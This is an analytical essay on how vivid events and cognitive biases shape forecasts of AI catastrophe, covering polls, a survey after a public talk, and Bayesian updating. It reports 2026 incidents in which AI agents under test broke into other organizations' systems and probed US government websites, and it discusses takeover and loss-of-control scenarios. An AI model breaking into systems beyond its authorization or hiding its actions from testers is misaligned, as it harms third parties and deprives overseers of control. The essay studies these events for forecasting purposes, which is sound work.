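| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. People who are unsure of a number often guess too close to the middle of the range, which can explain this pattern without vividness. The effect of vividness should appear in comparisons between causes with similar death tolls. Fire and drowning killed equally many people, but the students' estimate for fire was almost twice as high. They also thought homicide killed four times as many people as diabetes, when it killed about half as many. Lichtenstein and her co-workers suspected that newspaper coverage contributed to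 these errors, since newspapers reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. Participants did no better when they were told about the biases and asked to avoid them.

This result, which textbooks have repeated for decades, has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 American data together with data from 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people overestimated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones only in the American data. Across the three datasets, the data were five to seven times as likely if drama had no effect on people's judgements as if it had one. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among friends, relatives and acquaintances much more closely than they followed media coverage.

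People can apparently discount news coverage when they have better evidence, such as deaths among people they know. That is only mildly reassuring for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because nobody knows anyone who has died in one. Pachur also compared people's rankings of the causes of death, and a bias could double a probability without changing its rank.

### Ease of recall or number of cases

The people who heard the list of names may have judged by how many names they could recall, rather than by how easily the names came to mind. Another group, who had to write down the names they remembered, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others, so counting the recalled names would have led to the same mistake.

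In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) ran an experiment for which the two explanations predict opposite results. They asked 40 students to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive, and then to rate their assertiveness. Students found six occasions fairly easily but struggled to find twelve. Someone who judges by the number of cases should feel more assertive after recalling twelve, but the students rated themselves 6.3 out of 10 after recalling six and only 5.2 after twelve. When students recalled unassertive behavior instead, they rated themselves more assertive after twelve occasions (6.2) than after six (5.2).

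That first result was statistically weak, but a second experiment with 158 students produced the same pattern with smaller differences. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a third, in which the pattern disappeared when participants could blame their difficulty on distracting music. This suggests that people had been treating the feeling of difficulty as evidence about themselves.

If the effect is real, a surveyor could lower a respondent's probability of AI catastrophe by asking her to think of twelve ways it might happen. She would run out after five or six and might conclude that catastrophe is far-fetched. If the surveyor supplies the list instead, unpacking should raise her probability, because she gets the extra ways without having to search for them.

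There are good reasons to doubt the effect. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined published and unpublished studies and found a moderate average effect, about 0.4 standard deviations, even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. But Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a blog post by a psychologist, shows that this average depends heavily on a few tiny samples and falls to nearly zero when larger studies count for more. The post also describes a project that repeated 12 experiments on a large, nationally representative sample. Only the assertiveness experiment, with 1,323 participants, failed to replicate. A later preregistered replication also failed.

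The failed replications are more convincing than either set of statistical corrections, but they asked people about their own character, on which most adults have settled views. The blog post suggests that ease of recall may matter more when people have little stored knowledge, such as when they judge how expensive an unfamiliar shop is. Most people's views on AI catastrophe are probably more like their views on the shop than on their own character, so the effect could be larger for AI catastrophe, though these experiments did not test that.

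### Imagining an event

Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to recall, so they have to imagine them. Just before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. He reported in 1978 that those who had imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who had imagined Ford winning did. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported in 1982 that people who imagined something happening to them, such as being arrested, afterwards considered it more likely.

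Neither experiment gave people new evidence about the event, so the rise is hard to defend as learning. But both come from the same era of psychology as the assertiveness studies, when researchers rarely registered their plans in advance. The experiments are a reason to suspect that imagining an AI takeover makes people judge it more likely, but they are a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect.

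Adding detail to a scenario can have a similar effect, through the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes two groups of professional forecasters in the early 1980s. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a significantly higher number. In a later study, students about to travel to Bangkok were willing to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, which included that flight.

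Tversky and Kahneman also suggested, without testing it, that one compelling scenario makes it harder to think of others. They thought that people imagine simple sequences in which most things stay the same, and that in a conflict people attribute less initiative to the opponent than to themselves. A chess player, for example, discovers new possibilities when he switches sides. Someone who imagines an AI takeover may picture governments finding new responses while the AI system sticks to its original plan, which would make her estimate of the risk too low. A safety researcher who spends her days thinking about AI attacks may instead underestimate how well governments would adapt, and so overestimate the risk.

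### Unprecedented disasters and good stories

Yudkowsky argues that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened, so they have no example to recall. His main evidence is research on floods. Research from 1962 found that people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as roughly the worst they needed to worry about. Later work found that dams and levees, which prevent small floods, made people feel safe enough to take fewer precautions. The rarer floods that followed did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose.

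Safeguards on AI could produce the same false security if they stop minor accidents but leave large ones possible. But a low estimate for something unprecedented isn't necessarily biased. A person may have judged that the long record without an AI catastrophe is relevant evidence. One way to tell the difference is to have her read a detailed fictional account that contains nothing new to her. If her estimate rises, her first estimate probably relied on what she could picture.

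Fiction can also lead people to overrate futures that resemble films and novels, a tendency the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "good-story bias". Many films show human heroes defeating armies of robots, but few show humanity suddenly dying out without warning, because such a film would be dull. Bostrom advises shifting some probability from the dramatic scenarios to the boring ones, and possibly raising the total probability of catastrophe, since the boring ones are easy to leave out altogether.

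The effects of the two biases should vary across AI scenarios. The last column below is a prediction from the psychology, not a measurement of forecasters.

| Scenario | Real cases to recall | Appeal as a story | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by AI | None | High, and familiar from films | Either direction |
| Cyberattack using AI | Many | High | Too high for an attack, too low for an extreme one |
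| Slow loss of human influence | No clear case | Low, with no decisive moment | Too low |
| AI errors in infrastructure | Ordinary power cuts and software failures | Moderate, with no villain | Too low until a large accident, then too high |

Familiar stories about a sudden AI takeover can make one seem more plausible, but a forecaster who notices that her picture of a takeover comes from a film may overcorrect and dismiss the idea as science fiction.

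The same example of a cyberattack could cause two errors. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, people may expect more break-ins than they should. They may also assume, like the people on the flood plains, that future attacks will be about as bad as past ones. A survey with only a general question about "AI cyberattacks" would not reveal the second error, so it should include separate questions about an attack that kills thousands and one that kills a tenth of humanity.

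People could gradually lose influence by handing one decision after another to AI until they can no longer take them back. This scenario has no precedent and makes a dull story, so both biases would lead people to underrate it. Infrastructure accidents should also be easy to neglect, yet LEAP's forecasters named them, along with cyberattacks, as the most likely sources of a smaller AI disaster. Experts who think carefully about a question can evidently come up with undramatic answers, but the general public may find this harder.

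### When concern and coverage feed each other

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how availability can spread through a whole society, a process they called an availability cascade. A report makes a danger easy to imagine, so more people talk about it. Their concern gives journalists a reason to publish more reports, which make the danger even easier to imagine. Some people join in because they take other people's alarm as evidence. Others want to protect their reputations, because doubting a popular fear can look callous. Campaigners who understand the process can start a cascade on purpose.

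The 1970s debate over genetic engineering had some of these features. Biologists who voluntarily held back from certain experiments at first won praise for acting responsibly. As the argument grew heated, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The public eventually turned on the scientists whose caution had started the discussion.

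Suppose an incident justifies raising everyone's log odds by 0.2, but it starts a cascade in which each rise in concern produces enough new coverage to cause another rise half as large. The rises add up to 0.4 (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 and so on), so someone who started at 2% ends up at 3.0% when she should have moved only to 2.4%. If each rise caused another nine-tenths as large, the total would be 2.0 and she would end up at 13%. These numbers are illustrative, and Pachur's results suggest that coverage may influence judgements of risk less than Kuran and Sunstein assumed.

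A cascade can also keep concern too low. If worrying about AI makes a scientist look foolish, she may keep quiet, and her colleagues may take her silence to mean there is nothing to worry about. Finding a cascade therefore doesn't show whether the danger is real. Forecasting panels may also be prone to cascades, given how much weight participants in the adversarial collaboration gave to their peers' opinions.

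### What an evening at Harvard did to estimates

The Harvard audience mentioned earlier, whose starting estimates were high, heard a detailed case for expecting catastrophe in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. A moderator then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after. Soares and one co-author reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

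The median answer for extinction or severe disempowerment moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The study gives the new median as 70%, which is only the midpoint of that band. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 kept their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

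Vividness could explain this pattern, since newcomers had probably never pictured an AI catastrophe in such detail, but the arguments were also new to them, so persuasion explains it equally well. Everyone received the arguments and the imagery together, so the survey can't separate their effects. The study reports odds of 3,734 to 1 for its best-fitting explanation over pure chance, but this only compares a general tendency to move up with an equal tendency to move up or down, so it doesn't show why people moved.

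The survey also had no control group. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt they were expected to, although the survey was anonymous. The audience was self-selected and may have been unusually open to the speaker's case. A random sample of the public might have changed their answers more or less than this audience did.

A better experiment would recruit people who had signed up for surveys in general and randomly assign them to three groups. Two groups would read the same plain list of steps by which AI might cause a catastrophe, along with the main arguments for and against each step. One of them would then read the steps again as a story with characters, places and dialogue, while the other reread the list. The story would contain no additional reasons to expect a catastrophe, so if its readers gave higher probabilities, the difference would measure the effect of vividness.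 The third group would read about an unrelated subject, and comparing it with the group that reread the list would show how much the arguments themselves had persuaded people.

The researchers should also ask about a scenario that the story doesn't mention, such as AI errors in the power grid. Vividness should raise the estimate for the story's scenario more than the estimate for the unmentioned one. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect lasts. The experiment would need many more people than the Harvard survey had. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 3-point effect with 80% power takes about 400 people in each group.

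## What the AI incidents of 2026 did to opinion and forecasts

In the summer of 2026, the public heard a lot of vivid news about AI, much as the Harvard audience had heard a vivid talk in March. By September, pollsters reported that most Americans saw some risk of AI destroying humanity. But pollsters had rarely asked the same question before the news broke, so it is hard to tell whether the incidents changed many minds.

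### From the break-in to the call for a slowdown

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The dates of these disclosures matter more for public opinion than the dates of the break-ins.

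In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. On 8 September Evan Hubinger posted his estimate of more than 10%. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident at about the same time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in favor of slowing AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Mark Zuckerberg did not join them, but ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that his company had held back one of its models. By 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported.

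### Polls on either side of July

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2025) gives the results for June 2025, and YouGov (2026) gives those for spring 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll that the magazine The Argument finished five weeks before the break-in.

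Three polls followed in September. The research firm Public First ran one for Politico, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarizes it. The other two appeared in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table also includes the Yahoo News poll mentioned earlier.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | What people judged | Result |
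|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov | 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
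| The Argument | 29 May – 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried |
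| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Politico's 63% is weak evidence of how the incidents affected opinion, because poll results had already varied widely with the wording before July. In October 2025, Yahoo found that 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. About eight months later, The Argument found that only 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and nothing that happened in those months would explain such a large fall. Politico's figure is more than double The Argument's but only ten points above Yahoo's, so the apparent rise in fear of extinction depends on which earlier poll is used for comparison.

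The polls can even be read as showing a fall in the share of people who think AI is likely to destroy humanity. Of Politico's respondents, 17% thought it "almost certain" that AI would do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% chose "very small" and 7% saw no risk, according to *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* on the Russian news site 72news.ru. If only the top two answers count as thinking destruction likely, the share is 37%, 16 points below the Yahoo figure. The comparison therefore depends on whether "moderate risk" counts as likely. A person who agreed with LEAP's median expert that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 2% could easily call that a moderate risk, considering how many people would die, but would not call it likely.

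Quinnipiac's question is even easier to agree with, because someone can be concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival while thinking that it almost certainly won't cause extinction. Quinnipiac also recorded only about 2% of respondents as having no opinion, whereas 18% of YouGov's respondents in the spring chose "not sure". Without these people, Quinnipiac's figure would be 74% and YouGov's 54%, and the gap would shrink from 28 points to 20. In March, before the incidents, 80% of respondents in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were already very or somewhat concerned about AI in general.

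"Concerned" is also ambiguous. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, points out that people may answer YouGov's question by how likely they think extinction is or by how they feel about the possibility. Two people who both put the chance at 1% could then give opposite answers. People may also be inconsistent about what concerns them. In February 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. A month later, 45% were concerned about AI doing so. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since AI is only one of the technologies that might end the human race, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

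The Argument's poll suggests why answers may shift so easily. Only 6% of its voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two. This group made up more than nine in ten of those who considered extinction likely. They may feel they can do nothing about it, or expect it only in the distant future. But many of them have probably never acted on the belief or had to defend it, and a new set of answer options can change a belief like that even without any news.

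### Questions that pollsters repeated

Repeated questions are much better evidence because their wording stays fixed. Besides its question on extinction, YouGov asks in its polls for The Economist whether people trust AI to make ethical decisions. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) and *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (YouGov, 2026) report results from before and after the break-in, though the wording may differ slightly. Quinnipiac University (2026) tracks whether people expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) covers a panel whose members answer the same questions several months apart.

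| Question | Before the break-in | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in 2023, 37% in March 2025, 43% in June 2025, 45% in spring 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Don't trust AI to make ethical decisions (YouGov) | About 75% at the start of June 2026 | 73% on 25–27 July 2026 |
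| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | 42% in February–March 2026, 39% in June–July 2026 | No reading yet |

Opinion clearly worsened in Quinnipiac's polls, but before the incidents. The share who expected more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, then fell by two points by September 2026. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the real change since March was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. Someone who compared only April 2025 with September 2026 would see a nine-point rise and might attribute it to the break-ins.

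Fear of extinction may still have risen. An agent that breaks into a technology company has little to do with most people's daily lives, so someone could become much more afraid of a distant catastrophe and still give Quinnipiac the same answer. YouGov's extinction question would be a better test. It showed no steady trend before July, with 46% in 2023 and 45% in spring 2026.

In September, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A comparison over three years can't show whether liberals' concern rose before or after the break-in. Some of the political divide certainly predated it, since 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were already concerned in February, in the survey about "a technology"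 ending the human race.

A rough calculation suggests how the whole country may have answered. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News/YouGov (2026), 27% of adults were liberals and 31% were conservatives. If everyone else was as concerned in September as the whole country had been in the spring, the national figure would be about 49%, only four points higher than in the spring. For it to reach Politico's 63%, about 78% of people who are neither liberal nor conservative would have to be concerned. That seems unlikely, which is another sign that the wording of Politico's question raised its figure considerably.

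The Annenberg panel has the best design of the four. Of its 1,320 respondents in June and July, 1,241 had also taken part in February and March, and comparing each person's answers across the two rounds removes chance differences between samples. The average change in the share expecting a negative impact was −1.4 points (95% confidence interval −5.1 to +2.3). But interviews ended on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and one day before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. The result is therefore a baseline, and a third round of interviews would show far more about the incidents' effect on opinion than any poll published in September.

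In the same panel, opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over those four months, while views of AI's overall effect on the country stayed about the same. People evidently turned against one part of the AI industry without becoming gloomier about the technology, so a rise in one kind of worry doesn't show that another has risen.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey of 5,154 adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August, that may contain some of the missing evidence. The researchers could compare people who answered before 16 July with people who answered after 20 July. With about 2,000 in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a shift of four or five points. Early respondents may differ from late ones, so the researchers would also have to check that the two groups were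 similar in age, politics and use of AI.

On 20 October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that fears of AI had entered the top ten of Chapman University's annual survey for the first time. Although the report came out after the summer's events, Chapman had collected the answers in the spring, before anyone had heard of the break-in. The answers are therefore evidence that fear of AI was already growing by then.

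### What else was in the news

Even a well-measured rise in September would not have shown that the break-ins caused it. Public First began interviewing for Politico one day after Amodei's essay appeared. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) notes that warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the headlines at the time. About half the respondents thought that AI leaders who issue such warnings sincerely believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If people raised their estimates because an expert had told them to worry, they were responding to testimony rather than to an incident that is easy to picture.

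Voters may partly have followed the politicians they trust. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. In September, before Politico's interviews ended on the 15th, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligent AI and President Trump rejected the idea. On the last day of interviews, Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon led a forum in Washington called "The Pro-Human Assembly", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

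People polled later in September may also have been reacting to a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September. Other concerns about AI were growing at the same time, including its effects on jobs, electricity bills and the environment. Someone angry about a local data center may be more willing to agree that AI is dangerous in other ways.

A comparison group of people who had missed the news would help measure the incidents' effect on opinion, but the story was reported worldwide. Politico's study covered 12,407 people in six countries. 72news.ru gives figures of 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France, 47.7% for the United States and 45.1% for Germany. These are probably the shares who wanted a pause in AI development, because the American figure matches the 48% who favored one, though 72news.ru describes them as the shares who see a danger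 in AI. The similar figures suggest that American politics is not the main reason for wanting a pause. The incidents' effect can't be measured from these figures without earlier readings from the same countries.

Polls taken between late July and the end of August partly separate the break-in's effect from that of later events, because they came after the break-in but before Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the release of GPT-6 Astra. In late July, YouGov found that Americans' distrust of AI on ethical decisions was no higher than at the start of June. This is evidence against a large immediate loss of trust in AI, although three-quarters of Americans already distrusted it on ethics, so distrust had limited room to rise.

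The September warnings don't seem to have changed opinion on the pace of AI much either. In the same late-July poll, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. This comparison is weaker evidence than one pollster repeating the same question, because two polling organizations can get similar figures by coincidence.

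### Which dangers people fear most

Polls by Quinnipiac and CBS News both found that more people worried about humans using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% worried more about AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% worried more about autonomous agents. If vivid examples drive fear, the incidents should have made people more afraid of AI acting on its own, since the news was about agents doing things nobody had asked them to do.

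Neither result shows which fear had grown. Quinnipiac did not ask this question in its March poll, so the share most worried about autonomous agents could have risen to 33% from 20% over the summer, or fallen to 33% from 40%. A forced choice also hides equal changes in both fears. Someone who had become twice as worried about both misuse and agents would give the same answer as before.

The nearest earlier survey is YouGov's from the spring, in which people rated possible results of AI one at a time. They worried most about misleading video and audio deepfakes, with 63% very concerned. Political propaganda (56%) and the erosion of privacy (54%) also ranked near the top, while far fewer people were very concerned about the creation of harmful weapons (44%) or help for criminals (39%). In Chapman's survey, also from the spring, harm to the political process was the highest-ranked AI fear and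 third among all fears. People were therefore already very worried about what other people might do with AI.

Respondents also worried about losing control. "A decline of human oversight in decision-making" came second in YouGov's list, at 57%. But that phrase could describe either a bank letting software refuse loans or an agent ignoring its instructions, so the figure can't serve as a baseline for the fear of rogue agents.

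People still feared misuse more than rogue agents after two months of headlines about agents that broke into other companies' systems. This is weak evidence against the idea that people simply fear whatever was last in the news. One possible reason is that many people have seen a deepfake or received a fraudulent message, while almost nobody has dealt with a rogue agent. Pachur similarly found that people's estimates for causes of death followed the cases they knew of personally more closely than media coverage.

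### Experts and AI forecasters

The effect of the incidents on experts is unmeasured, because no expert panel has published answers to the same question about AI catastrophe from both before and after July. LEAP's ninth wave closed on 10 June, a month before the break-in, and AI Impacts collected the answers to its latest survey in December 2024. LEAP's answers would make a good baseline, because the Forecasting Research Institute could ask the same people the same question again. It would need to compare each person's two answers in log odds, because changes in such low probabilities are hard to see in percentage points.

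The institute's AI forecasters can't fill the gap, because AIRO started on 11 September. Over the next two weeks, its models' figure for 2050 fell even though warnings about AI were widespread. This suggests that their estimates don't simply reflect the tone of the news, but with only four models the fall may mean little.

The institute may still be able to get forecasts from AI models based only on what was known before July, which it can't do with human experts because they can't forget the summer's news. It could run AIRO's models again, letting them search only pages published before 11 July, and compare the results with those of an unrestricted search. This wouldn't work for any model that had learned about the incidents during training, and the institute would have to check that the older pages had not changed since.

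Hinton's public estimates can't show whether his view changed either. He still gave his usual 10% to 20% in September, but for a different outcome from those in his earlier estimates.

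## Working out how far an incident should move a forecast

The break-in at Hugging Face was both a vivid story and evidence about what AI agents do when a test goes wrong. A forecaster can separate the two influences by working out how far the evidence alone should move her forecast, then comparing that with how far she actually moved it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds:

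new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that an AI catastrophe will happen by 2050, and the evidence is that AI agents in a company's test broke into another organization's systems in 2026.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 2%, like LEAP's median expert. She thinks such a break-in had a 90% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. The Bayes factor is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so her odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.0306 and her forecast rises to 3%.

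A move to 10% would need a factor of about 5.4, which is more than her own estimates allow. Even if the break-in had been certain to happen in a world heading for catastrophe, the factor would be only 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, and her forecast would rise to 3.3%. To justify 10%, she would have to believe that a break-in had at most an 18% chance in a world that stays safe. That would be inconsistent with her view in June that such accidents were bound to happen sooner or later.

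If an incident is what one would expect both from AI getting out of control and from ordinary carelessness in a young industry, the factor is close to 1. After an incident, people can easily forget the second probability and point out only that the incident is what one would expect if AI were getting out of control.

Forecasters can use the same reasoning to tell informative details from vivid ones. A famous victim makes a story easier to remember but should not move the forecast, because agents are about as likely to hit a famous company whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Forecasters should also count a break-in only once, however many articles cover it. If investigators found that agents had deliberately hidden their actions from the people running a test, that detail would need its own factor, because it is more likely if AI is hard to control.

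### One incident, several scenarios

The factor also depends on which path to catastrophe the forecaster has in mind. This table splits her 2% into three scenarios. All the figures are illustrative. Each factor compares the chance of the break-in under that scenario with its 60% chance in a future without catastrophe.

| Scenario | Forecast before | Chance of the break-in if this is coming | Bayes factor | Forecast after |
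|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1.20% | 97% | 1.62 | 1.92% |
| AI-aided pandemic | 0.50% | 75% | 1.25 | 0.62% |
| Attack on infrastructure | 0.30% | 87% | 1.45 | 0.43% |
| Any AI catastrophe | 2.00% | 90% | 1.50 | 2.97% |

The break-in is most relevant to loss of control, because the agents did something nobody had asked them to do. It is weaker evidence about whether AI will help someone make a virus, though it may suggest that companies are careless about safeguards in general. If the forecaster raised her pandemic estimate as steeply as her estimate for loss of control, she should suspect that she was reacting to general alarm, since the incident has little to do with pandemics.

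### Honest disagreement about the factor

Two people can start at 2%, agree on the 90% and still reach very different forecasts, because nobody can look up the 60%, the chance of a break-in in a safe world. One of them may know how hastily companies set up their tests and put that chance at 85%. Her factor is then 1.06, and her new forecast is 2.1%. The other may assume that any company able to keep AI safe could also isolate a test, and put the chance at 30%. His factor is 3, and his forecast rises to 5.8%. They disagree about how AI companies work, not because headlines swayed either of them, and evidence about past tests could bring their forecasts closer.

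They could also disagree about the 90%. A forecaster might expect a real catastrophe to come with little warning, because an early scare would lead governments and companies to act in time. If she gives the break-in only a 50% chance in a world heading for catastrophe, her factor is 0.83 and her forecast should fall to 1.7%. Lowering her forecast after bad news would not by itself show complacency.

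This freedom can also hide bias. An event tends to seem more predictable than it was once people know it happened, which raises the 60% and shrinks the factor. Shock can do the opposite by making the incident seem unthinkable in a safe world. A forecaster who picks her probabilities after the incident can therefore justify almost any reaction.

### How people respond to weak and strong evidence

A Bayes factor of 1.5 is fairly weak evidence, and people tend to overreact to weak evidence. For *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) ran a version of a classic experiment in which people judge which of two bags a poker chip came from. The 500 participants started from even chances and received one clue, whose strength took one of 16 values. They moved too little when the clue justified a probability of at least 67%, and too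 far when it justified less than 60%. They treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were. The estimated switch from overreaction to underreaction came at 64%, or a Bayes factor of 1.8.

The researchers summarise the pattern in a formula:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (actual strength)^0.76

If strength is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which fits the switch at 64%, people would treat a factor of 1.5 as if it were 1.56. A forecaster at 2% would then move to 3.1% instead of 3.0%, so this error is too small to explain a jump to 10% after a single incident.

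Overreaction could explain such a jump after a long run of minor news. Suppose 20 separate events each justify multiplying the odds by 1.05. Together they should move a forecaster from 2% to 5.1%, but if she overreacts to each one as the formula predicts, she will end up at 10.7%. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people pay too little attention to the number of clues, which would make her forecast rise less. The participants also knew exactly how reliable each clue was, which nobody knows about AI news.

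Betting and financial markets show a similar pattern. In data on more than 20,000 sporting events and on options on the S&P 500 share index, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. News is usually weak evidence about distant outcomes, so the researchers interpret the excess movement as overreaction to weak evidence. Forecasts for 2050 should be especially prone to this overreaction.

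The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), arguing that a single event should rarely change anyone's view much. His main example is whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. Suppose someone considers two theories equally likely, one putting the chance of a lab-leak pandemic at 33% per decade and the other at 10%. Her overall estimate is about 21%. Proof that Covid-19 was a lab leak should raise it to 27.5%, and proof that it wasn't should lower it to about 20%. He argues that if 27.5% would justify banning dangerous research, 20% probably would too.

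The small change depends on his choice of theories. If the second theory had given 1% instead of 10%, one confirmed leak would have raised the estimate from 17% to 32%. Views on AI differ by far more than a factor of three, so an incident could be very informative if rival views gave it very different probabilities. But the adversarial collaboration found that people with rival views seldom disagree much about what will happen soon.

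Alexander allows for large updates when an investigation reveals a cause that a forecaster's model had left out, or when something happens that she had considered nearly impossible. A break-in at a badly configured test meets neither condition for anyone who already expected companies to make such mistakes, though it might meet both if there were evidence that agents had planned it over several months.

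### Why expected forecasts must average to today's

Before the incident, the forecaster at 2% could already have worked out what she would think afterwards. Her chance of seeing a break-in was 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6, or about 61%. If it happened, she would go to 3%. If it didn't, she would go to 0.5%. Weighted by their chances, the two later forecasts average to the present one:

0.61 × 3% + 0.39 × 0.5% = 2%

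Yudkowsky calls this rule "conservation of expected evidence" in his post of that name. It holds because the chance of a catastrophe is the chance of both a break-in and a catastrophe plus the chance of a catastrophe without a break-in. Statisticians had used the result long before, and *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites a 1983 paper by Goldstein for it.

Yudkowsky's example of what goes wrong without the rule is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. An accused woman's life counted as proof of her guilt whether it had been bad or good, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Someone would reason the same way about AI if she took a break-in as proof of danger and a quiet year as proof that AI systems were hiding what they could do. A sceptic would make the same mistake if he found a quiet year reassuring and then found a break-in reassuring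 because somebody had caught it.

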